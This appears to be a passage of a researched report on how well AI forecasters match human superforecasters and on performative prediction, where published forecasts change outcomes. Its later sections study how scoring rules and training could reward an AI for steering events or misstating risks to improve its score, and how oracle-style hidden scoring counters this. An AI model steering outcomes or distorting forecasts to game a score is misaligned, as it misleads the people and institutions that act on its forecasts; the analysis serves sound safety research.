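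In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots scored nearly as well as the Pros. Metaculus (2026) chose the ten best of 173 bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, then compared the bots' combined forecasts with those of ten Pros on 99 other questions. The bots scored 1.25 points less per question than the Pros (95% interval from 4.87 less to 2.37 more, p = 0.247). In the spring 2025 comparison, they had scored 20 points less.

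These points come from the log score, multiplied by 100. On the yes/no questions, the bots were 2.5 points behind the Pros, which is roughly the gap between giving 78% and giving 80% to what happened. With the previous year's gap, the bots would have given 69% where the Pros gave 80%.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins. Individual Pros still took nine of the top ten places, though they had read one another's forecasts and so already had some of the benefit of working as a team.

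The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to both people and bots. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs took three of the top five places in the Cup that ended in September 2026. One man in Texas built the winning AI and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the scoring suits a program that can revise every forecast every day, because it rewards being closest to the truth for longest.

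Much of the gap between bots and the average entrant comes from how many questions each forecasts on. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to those of a stringent contest, even though Preseen came third that spring.

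Contests can also reward exaggerated confidence. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, many questions depend on a close election. A bot that picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate were certain to win has an even chance of an outstanding score.

### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be distinguished from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to a 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead separated likely from unlikely events as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The top AI system, from the startup Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions,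 which the institute considers the better test of judgement.

FRI tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results is evidence of a difference in accuracy, but a test with wide margins of error can easily miss a moderate difference, so they aren't evidence of equal accuracy either.

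The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity between AI systems and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It also warns that it last surveyed superforecasters in 2024. A 2026 AI system can't be fairly tested on 2024 questions, so FRI compares scores on different questions after adjusting for difficulty, and it expects the adjustment to become less reliable over time. In the same announcement, FRI reported that 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

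Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasters in this comparison stopped forecasting two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is sound, though limited. The superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. This probably made the superforecasters in the comparison somewhat less accurate. They still had some of the benefit of a group, because FRI compares the AIs with the median of their forecasts.

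Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement. FRI's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A database helps answer both. This criticism is important for anyone who wants forecasts of rare disasters.

Some of Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. Good Judgment says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small. It also quotes Metaculus as saying that the Pros had won every season by a large margin, but the spring 2026 result has made that statement out of date.

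It also relies on a Financial Times backtest of an AI system on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which the AI only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% probability when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 includes little more than a dozen. A forecaster who regularly gives 100% probabilities will also eventually be wrong and receive an infinite log loss.

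FRI has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would settle the complaint about old forecasts. No results seem to have appeared yet. For now, the Metaculus comparison is the better evidence of near-parity, because bots and Pros answered the same questions in the same months. It supports the view that the best AIs are about as accurate as a good human team on questions that resolve within a few months.

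### What copying the market price is worth

An entrant on ForecastBench can get a good score on market questions without forecasting anything, by repeating the price it is shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post without peer review, calculates that score. For each market question, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the market price was 80%, an AI forecast 90% and the event happens, the AI's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, where a negative score means the AI did better than the market. Someone who copied the market price from the due date would get exactly zero on every question.

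FRI turns the average into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

Here C is the market's own average Brier score, 0.0769 in August 2026. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores about 50. Copying the market price on the due date would score 72.3. Entrants see a price ten days older and a little less accurate, and copying it would score 70.9. The superforecasters score 75.6, and Cassi AI's system scores 76.6.

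Copying pays so well because a price already contains the research of everyone who has traded on the question. Many of the questions are also nearly decided, since half of them have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. FRI gives its own baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Without it their typical index is 51.5, hardly better than always saying 50%. With it they reach 68.1, which is still less than they would get by repeating the price, so their own contribution made the forecasts worse. (These baseline models can't search the news, so the comparison says little about specialised systems.)

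Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of these had a real advantage, about two would seem to beat the market by luck, which matches the number observed.

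Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI recruited as its reference in 2024, but not for Cassi AI's system, which FRI named because it had scored well, probably on many of the same questions. The superforecasters' result, however, rests on only 57 questions. Its 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and would include zero if related questions raised the variance by only a quarter.

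The description of the scoring method appears correct. Putting the adjusted scores of −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi AI's system into the formula gives 75.6 and 76.6, the figures on FRI's leaderboard. FRI also confirmed to Dominus that it scores these entries against the price on the due date.

Dominus's headline claim is that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, but the test used the price on the due date, ten days later, which none of them saw. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries score no higher than they would have by copying the later price, and 204 score no higher than they would have by copying the price they were shown. The share of entries that add nothing to what they were given is therefore about 75%, not 88%. The best forecasters' advantage over the price they saw is also larger than the test suggests, and nobody has shown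 that it would fail the correction.

Comparing index figures from different months can mislead, because the index, unlike the adjusted scores, shifts as the difficulty of the question pool changes. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported an index of 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because harder questions had entered the pool and raised C by 37%.

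Finding out which systems copy the market price is harder. Good Judgment reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices available to it. One of the leading anonymous entries was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But a good forecaster will often agree with a good market, and the superforecasters used the price too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. To test how well an AI forecasts without the market price, an auditor has to withhold the price and block searches for it. This matters for risk forecasts because most risks have no market.

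### Few calibration results for the newest systems

Parity in accuracy doesn't show that events an AI gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, because high resolution can make up for poor calibration in the overall score. Few reliability diagrams or expected calibration errors seem to have been published for the specialised systems of 2026, especially for low probabilities. FRI's parity announcement includes neither.

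Li and colleagues split the Brier score of Claude Opus, a general-purpose model that answered without search. For events from the end of June 2025 onwards, the reliability term was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a score of 0.193. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the stated probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points from the observed frequencies. With 1,500 questions in ten bins, chance alone would add only about 0.001 to the reliability term. Recalibration could at best have improved the score to 0.181. Li and colleagues don't report separately on forecasts below 5% or 10%. The late training cutoffs may also have made the models look more accurate than they were.

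Indirect evidence suggests that bots in live tournaments have been miscalibrated. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of its 2025 bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions, a gain that would not have been possible if their forecasts had already been well calibrated.

In autumn 2025, 38% of the prizewinning bots had a built-in minimum and maximum probability, and these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. The limits protect a bot when it misreads a question or relies on an outdated article, since one such error can erase a season's gains under a log score. They also make the bot useless for extreme risks. If a developer sets the minimum at 2%, the bot will give 2% to both a one-in-a-thousand disaster and a one-in-a-million disaster. An auditor should ask whether a system has a minimum before interpreting its low forecasts.

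FRI already publishes the forecasts needed for a better check. Some entries include forecasts on more than 3,000 market questions that have since settled, about half of them with prices near 0% or 100%. An auditor who counts a 99% forecast as a 1% forecast of the opposite might therefore have about 1,500 forecasts of unlikely events. By the sample sizes given earlier, that is enough to tell a true rate of 1% from 2% if the questions are independent, but far too few to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

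### A comparison on political risk

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists political forecasts by the AIs Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of the Metaculus community and political experts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, publishes the AIs' reasons in full and keeps questions on display after they have settled or been cancelled, so failed forecasts stay visible.

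The forecasts were made on different dates. Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, Preseen's on 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch's between 7 and 27 July. The experts could answer until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. An expert might therefore have seen six weeks of news that was unavailable to Mantic's system. Any difference between their forecasts may be due to that news rather than to skill.

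Bright Line Watch also shows two versions of the experts' forecasts, the original and one corrected for pessimism. The choice of version could change how the experts compare with the AIs, so the auditor has to choose one before the outcomes are known. The experts answered only six of the questions. Telling a 50% chance from a 60% chance takes about 150 independent events, so six are enough to identify a forecaster who is wildly wrong but too few to rank the rest.

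Bright Line Watch's best-known numbers are experts' ratings of American democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. In *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the experts place it closest to Poland, at 63, and Mexico, at 60. These ratings look like percentages, but they don't predict any outcome that an auditor could check.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent records in other fields have repeatedly underestimated AI. The best-documented case is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those were about how well AI would do at mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the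 results AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If one surprise decided all of them, the chance that all four would happen could be as high as the lowest of the four forecasts, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and a good forecaster will sometimes be that unlucky. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which is too low to attribute to bad luck, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500.

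According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts see the misses as one large error and expect AI forecasts to improve, while others suspect that the usual method fails in this field. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. With AI, people who reasoned from a general theory, such as scaling laws, have done better. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

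The two readings imply different patterns in forecasts made after the first surprise. Forecasters who were merely unlucky about the pace of progress in 2022 should have noticed and raised their estimates by 2024, and their later errors should fall in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters have instead been too low every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, which may be the latest example. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems. Whether this counts depends on whether the proof holds up and on the exact terms of the question.

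Repeated misses in one direction suggest a bias, but four years is a short run. If each year counts as one observation and a forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low, the forecaster would be too low four years in a row about 6% of the time. People also compile lists of failed forecasts by looking for failures, and nobody seems to keep an equally careful list of AI advances that came later than expected.

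The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so the results don't suggest that they were too cautious about technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

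Across all the settled questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Extending a trend has worked at least once for forecasting AI. In October 2025, FRI extended the trend on ForecastBench and estimated that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced that they had probably reached parity four months before the central estimate, well inside the interval.

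The repeated misses probably come from a fault in the method rather than a single piece of bad luck, but they don't show how large a correction the forecasts need. Raising every AI-related probability would be crude. FRI's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster does this when asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, giving higher numbers on all AI questions without working out what those views imply for each. An auditor can do better by setting a list of AI questions every few months, before anyone knows the answers, and scoring AI topics separately from the rest.

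### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

AI systems now also forecast the damage that AI itself will do. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

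Some people who build AI give far higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. This event is more extreme than AIRO's and has less time to happen, so its probability can't be higher than AIRO's figure for 2050. Hubinger's figure is therefore more than twice the AI forecasters', and probably much more than that. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

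The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on any of these probabilities because no tested model or method supports them. It does not object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises an FRI panel on AI progress. It objects that people read a probability as the result of a calculation even when it is a guess. The record of AI forecasters only partly answers this objection. It shows that the method works on elections and share prices over a few months, but no one has shown that it works on an unprecedented catastrophe over decades.

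AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters are an attempt to close this gap. As Harford points out, people can observe a loss of a thousand lives, and forecasts of such losses may help us judge forecasts of larger ones. They would work like seed questions on the same subject as the risk that can't be observed directly. If AI caused disasters of this size much more often than the forecasters expected, that would be a strong reason to distrust their estimate of the probability of a billion deaths.

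Success at forecasting the smaller disasters would be less informative. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long-term danger, so their accuracy is no guide to whose estimate to believe.

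## Why scoring rules fail when a forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't change the probability of the event. A public forecast may change it, because people read the forecast and act on it.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described an invented bank that was sound in 1932 when a rumour spread that it was about to fail. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, which ruined the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He thought war could also start this way, if two nations believe it is inevitable and arm against each other. A self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", changes people's behaviour in ways that stop it from coming true. Predictions about Halley's comet are neither self-fulfilling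 nor self-defeating, because they don't affect its orbit.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can pass an audit that they ought to fail. If an AI gives each of ten sound banks a 90% chance of failing, and the forecasts cause runs that ruin nine of them, the AI looks perfectly calibrated. Merton warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the start. Self-defeating forecasts can fail an audit that they ought to pass. If a warning makes a hospital repair its network and so prevents the predicted harm, the forecast scores badly.

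### When an accurate public forecast exists

Social scientists have long asked whether a public forecast can be accurate after people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that accurate forecasts can exist even when they influence the outcome.

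When a forecaster publishes the probability p, the event then happens with probability g(p). A forecast is a fixed point if g(p) = p, so it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. For a yes/no event, at least one fixed point exists if g is continuous, which means that it has no sudden jumps. The difference g(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1.

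There can be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. The probability of a run after report p is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts would be accurate, but they would have very different consequences for the bank. There is only one fixed point if the reaction is weak enough that g always changes by less than some fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the forecast.

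There may be no fixed point if people act on a threshold. Suppose the risk of an epidemic is 40%, but the government takes emergency measures that cut it to 5% whenever the forecast exceeds 30%. Any forecast up to 30% is then at least 10 percentage points too low, and any forecast above 30% is more than 25 points too high, so no published forecast is accurate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such sudden changes in outcome are common wherever decision-makers act on thresholds. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities are below a cut-off.

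Even in the epidemic example, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose the forecaster faces many such cases, and forecasts 30% in 72% of them and 31% in the rest. An epidemic follows 40% of the 30% forecasts and 5% of the 31% forecasts. The average forecast and the frequency of epidemics are then both about 30%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn a random strategy of this kind from data, however abruptly people react. The method builds on research into randomized calibration that Foster and Vohra began.

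This answers the old question only in a weak sense. An auditor who puts all forecasts from 25% to 35% in one bin would find the epidemic forecaster perfectly calibrated, even though every forecast was wrong by at least 10 percentage points.

### What the Brier score rewards

Suppose that when a forecaster reports probability p, the event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The only accurate report is 40%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The expected score for any report is 0.2 + 0.1p, and lower scores are better, so the best-scoring report is 0%, with an expected score of 0.20. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore say that the event is impossible, even though it will then happen 20% of the time.

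The reason is visible in the formula for the expected score, with g(p) in place of the fixed belief:

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))

The first term of the expected score rewards agreement between the forecast and the event's probability once the forecast is made. The second is smallest when the event is almost certain to happen or not to happen. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the forecaster can't change the second term, so only agreement matters. A performative forecast, which does affect the outcome, can change both terms, so the forecaster can also gain by making the outcome easier to predict.

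The table compares the accurate report with the best-scoring one for three reactions. In the last row, warnings reduce the risk, as they might if a hospital improves its security in response. (That formula holds for reports up to 60%, above which the risk is zero.)

| Probability after report p | Accurate report | Its expected score | Best-scoring report | Probability after that report | Its expected score |
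|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 40% | 0.240 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.3 + 0.2p | 37.5% | 0.234 | 33% | 37% | 0.233 |
| 0.3 − 0.5p | 20% | 0.160 | 27.5% | 16% | 0.149 |

With the weaker reaction in the second row, moving the report from 37.5% to 33% worsens agreement by about 0.001 and improves predictability by about 0.002. A small move away from the accurate report can nearly always improve the score, because the loss in agreement grows with the square of the move, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to it. The main exception is an accurate report of exactly 50%, where a small move in either direction barely changes how predictable the event is.

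The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. For risks below 50%, the forecaster scores best by understating the risk if forecasts are self-fulfilling and by overstating it if they are self-defeating. In both cases, the false report makes the disaster less likely than an accurate report would. For events that are more likely than not, the forecaster has an incentive to make them even more likely.

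In the bank-run example, the report with the lowest expected Brier score is 100%. It raises the probability of a run to 94.6%, which gives an expected score of 0.054. The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, so the Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank to the one that probably ruins it.

The log score limits the error but doesn't remove it. It rules out a forecast of 0%, which would incur an infinite loss if the event happened. But with the reaction 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecaster still gets the best expected score by understating the risk, reporting about 18% when the event then happens 29% of the time.

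### Rare risks

Let b be the influence of the forecast, so that raising the report by 10 points changes the probability by 10b points. Under the Brier score, if the best-scoring report lies between 0% and 100%, it differs from the resulting probability by the absolute value of b times the report's distance from 50%. In the second row of the table, this error is 0.2 × 17 points, or about 3 points.

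Very little influence is therefore enough to distort forecasts of rare events, whose probabilities are far from 50%. Suppose the accurate forecast of a catastrophe is 1%, and raising the forecast by 10 percentage points would raise the risk by 0.2 points. The best-scoring report is then 0%, although the risk would still be 0.98%. If raising the forecast instead lowers the risk at the same rate, the best-scoring report is 1.9%, about twice the real risk. In either case the expected score improves by only about 0.0001, so to exploit the effect a forecaster would need to know very well how the risk responds to the forecast, or learn it from a huge number of outcomes.

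### Looking for a better scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate report scores best for some reactions to the forecast, including mild ones with a single fixed point. They also show that, under fairly weak conditions, a randomly drawn smooth reaction has zero chance of making a report between 0% and 100% both accurate and best-scoring.

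For yes/no events, however, they can make the error as small as they like if they know an upper limit on the influence. Their solution uses the convex curve that defines each proper rule. This curve plots an honest forecaster's expected score against the probability of the event. Its slope is the reward for making the event more likely, and its curvature is the penalty for misreporting. The report that maximizes the expected score has an error equal to the influence times the slope divided by the curvature. The Brier score has constant curvature and a slope that grows with the distance from 50%, which gives the rule in the last section.

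On an exponential curve, e^(Kq), the slope divided by the second derivative is 1/K at every probability q. With K = 100 and an influence of at most 0.5, the error can't exceed half a percentage point. But a given small misreport lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much when the probability is two thirds as when it is one half, so an AI trained with this rule might learn almost nothing about events with a probability near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this fault, even if the auditor considers only probabilities between 25% and 75%.

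When several reports would each be accurate if made, the exponential rule also gives the forecaster an incentive to choose the highest of these fixed points, while its mirror image favors the lowest. In the bank example, the highest is a 90% chance of a run.

For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast influences the outcome only weakly, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence. Splitting the question into several yes/no questions and summing the scores doesn't help if the probabilities must still add up to 100%, because the total is a scoring rule for the original question. This limit affects risk forecasts that distinguish between outcomes such as no outbreak, a local outbreak and a pandemic.

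To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. They abandoned 52 of these because the calculation took too long. Under the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about the error of a forecast that is 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138.

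These figures show that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but they are little evidence of how large it is in practice. The random reactions let the forecast shift the probabilities of all five outcomes, often by a lot, and the simulated forecaster knew exactly how. A real forecaster usually has less influence and knows much less about how people will react.

### Penalties for misreporting

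Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether the threat of a fine could keep forecasters honest. A forecaster receives a score but also risks a fine if an investigation, similar to a court demanding a bank's internal documents, finds a false report. The expected fine grows with the distance between the reported probability and the event's probability before the forecast.

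In Chan's "drift" model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose it starts at 30% and moves a quarter of the way. Under the Brier score alone, the best report is 20%. Adding a fine for departing from 30% moves the best report closer to 30%. It is 25% if the expected fine is half the squared distance between the report and 30%, and 29% if the fine is nine times as large. Chan proves that for any starting probability between 0% and 100% except 50%, no finite fine makes that probability the best report under any strictly proper rule.

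In Chan's "reversion" model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may not bother to vote. The forecaster then overstates probabilities below 50% and understates those above it, the reverse of the errors in the drift model. Chan's calculations suggest that the Brier and spherical scores distort forecasts less than the log score in the reversion model, but none of the three is consistently best in the drift model. An auditor who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast therefore can't tell which rule will distort it least.

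In the reversion model, an "honest" report can also mean two things. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance before any forecast. Chan counts 90% as the honest report, but publishing it lowers the candidate's chance to 64%. Oesterheld and colleagues would instead treat the fixed point, about 78%, as honest. Readers who want to know the candidate's chance after the forecast is published need the 78%. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as manipulation when every possible forecast changes the outcome.

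Two practical problems remain even if everyone agrees on the definition. An investigator can hardly measure how far a report is from the true probability without already knowing that probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. In the paper that introduced the term, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a default, which makes the default more likely. They distinguish two kinds of prediction:

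- a performatively stable prediction has the best expected score given the outcomes that follow from publishing it;
- a performatively optimal prediction has the best expected score when each possible prediction is judged by the outcomes that it would itself produce.

If a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, then 40% is the stable forecast, but 0% is the optimal one. A forecast of 40% is stable because the event then happens 40% of the time, and no other forecast would score better if that frequency stayed fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that for probability forecasts under a strictly proper rule, a stable prediction is the same as a fixed point.

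Repeated retraining can reach the stable prediction even if nobody knows how people react to forecasts. Suppose the AI first reports 0% and the event happens 20% of the time. After the developer retrains the AI on these outcomes, it reports 20%, and the event happens 30% of the time. The next reports are 30%, 35% and 37.5%, with each round halving the distance to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the reaction is weak enough and the scoring rule meets certain smoothness and convexity conditions. If people react only when the forecast crosses a threshold, the reports may never settle. In the epidemic example, they would alternate between 40% and 5% forever.

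They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictions are close together when the influence is weak, like the 37.5% and 33% in the table. When the influence is strong, the two predictions can be as far apart as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable prediction can be the one with the worst expected score. For instance, if the event's probability after report p is 0.05 + 0.9p, the only stable prediction is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Reporting 0% or 100% gives an expected score of 0.05.

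*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal prediction but often accepts a stable one because it is easier to find and verify. Someone who has to act on a risk forecast has more reason to want the stable one. An "optimal" forecast of 0% for an event that happens 20% of the time is a poor basis for a decision, however good its score. But a stable forecast can still do harm, since even a 90% forecast of a bank run can be stable.

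### Which training methods reward steering

An AI does not necessarily steer events just because a scoring rule would reward it for doing so. The results above describe a forecaster who knows how people will react and chooses the report with the best expected score. An AI system may do neither, depending largely on how its developer trained it.

Training on a fixed archive of past events doesn't reward an AI for steering events. If the archive records that a bank failed in 2023, nothing the AI now says can change that. Because its report can't affect the outcome, the ordinary proof of propriety applies, and the AI gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The archive can still contain the effects of other people's forecasts, such as a bank run that followed a newspaper's warning. The AI may then be inaccurate once its own forecasts start to influence events, but training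 hasn't rewarded it for influencing them.

Training on new events doesn't necessarily reward steering either, if the developer treats each outcome as given and adjusts the forecast towards it. In the retraining example, this makes the reports approach 40% even though 0% would score better. In the bank-run example, the final report depends on the first one. Retraining would lead the AI to 10% from a first report of 50%, and to 90% from a first report of 70%, so an accident of training would determine whether the bank is likely to survive or fail.

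In the comparison of five training rewards, the model's eight answers to a question competed with one another and were scored on the same outcome. If a developer used this method on live events and published one of the answers, any effect that answer had on the outcome would affect all eight rewards. Similar answers would gain or lose about equally, so steering the outcome would give an answer little advantage over the others.

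The incentive is much stronger if each forecast has its own audience and outcome, and the developer rewards the AI for the resulting score. Suppose an AI publishes separate forecasts for thousands of small banks, and depositors react to a forecast of p by making the predicted event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Forecasts near 0% would on average score better than forecasts near 40%, so training would make them more common even if the AI didn't understand why they score better.

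A developer can also accidentally reward steering when choosing between versions of a system. If one version reports 0% for half the banks and another reports 40% for the rest, their expected Brier scores are 0.20 and 0.24. About 660 independent forecasts per version are enough to detect this difference with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. A developer who looked only at the scores would keep the first version, whose forecasts are 20 points too low. A calibration check would expose the error, because a fifth of the events given 0% would happen. But it wouldn't reveal an AI that chose a self-fulfilling 90% forecast of a bank run over an equally accurate 10% forecast.

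*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists both competition between companies and this kind of selection among the ways an AI could come to steer events without being directly trained to. Another is that the AI searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score, either because its developer built it that way or because it learned to during training.

Hudson also suggests that an AI trained only on historical data could start to steer events once it knows that people act on its forecasts. On past events, an AI that tries to be accurate and one that tries to get a good score would give the same forecasts, so neither training nor a good backtest record can show which aim the AI has learned. The difference would appear only after deployment. This is a hypothesis about how AI systems might generalize, and Hudson offers no evidence that any current forecaster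 behaves this way.

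## Ways to score forecasts that influence events

To fairly score a forecast that influences events, an auditor can hide it until the outcome is known, ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, or make two forecasters compete. Each method can restore the incentive to forecast honestly, but only under conditions that real decisions often don't meet.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

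A forecast that nobody reads can't change the outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this fact to design a scoring method for oracles, which they define as AIs that can act on the world only by answering questions. After the AI gives its forecast, a random draw decides whether people will see it. If the forecast stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. If people see the forecast, the AI gets a reward of zero whatever happens.

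The forecast therefore affects the AI's reward only when it stays hidden, and in those cases the usual proof of propriety holds, so the best forecast is the probability of the event if nobody reads it. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of a cyberattack if it gets no warning, and a 4% chance if it reads a 10% forecast and repairs its network. The best forecast is then 10%. A hospital deciding whether to repair its network needs this figure, but it is far too high for an insurer who wants to know how often hospitals that have read the forecast will be attacked.

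Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. For that company, only a published forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have matched the resulting profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

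Hiding forecasts is harmful when they are warnings. An auditor needs about 70 scored forecasts to tell a risk of 10% from one of 20%, by the sample sizes given earlier. If the draw hides one forecast in twenty, the AI has to make 1,400 forecasts to get 70 hidden ones. If a warning cuts the risk of an attack from 10% to 4%, the 70 hospitals that don't get one will suffer about four more attacks than if they had been warned.

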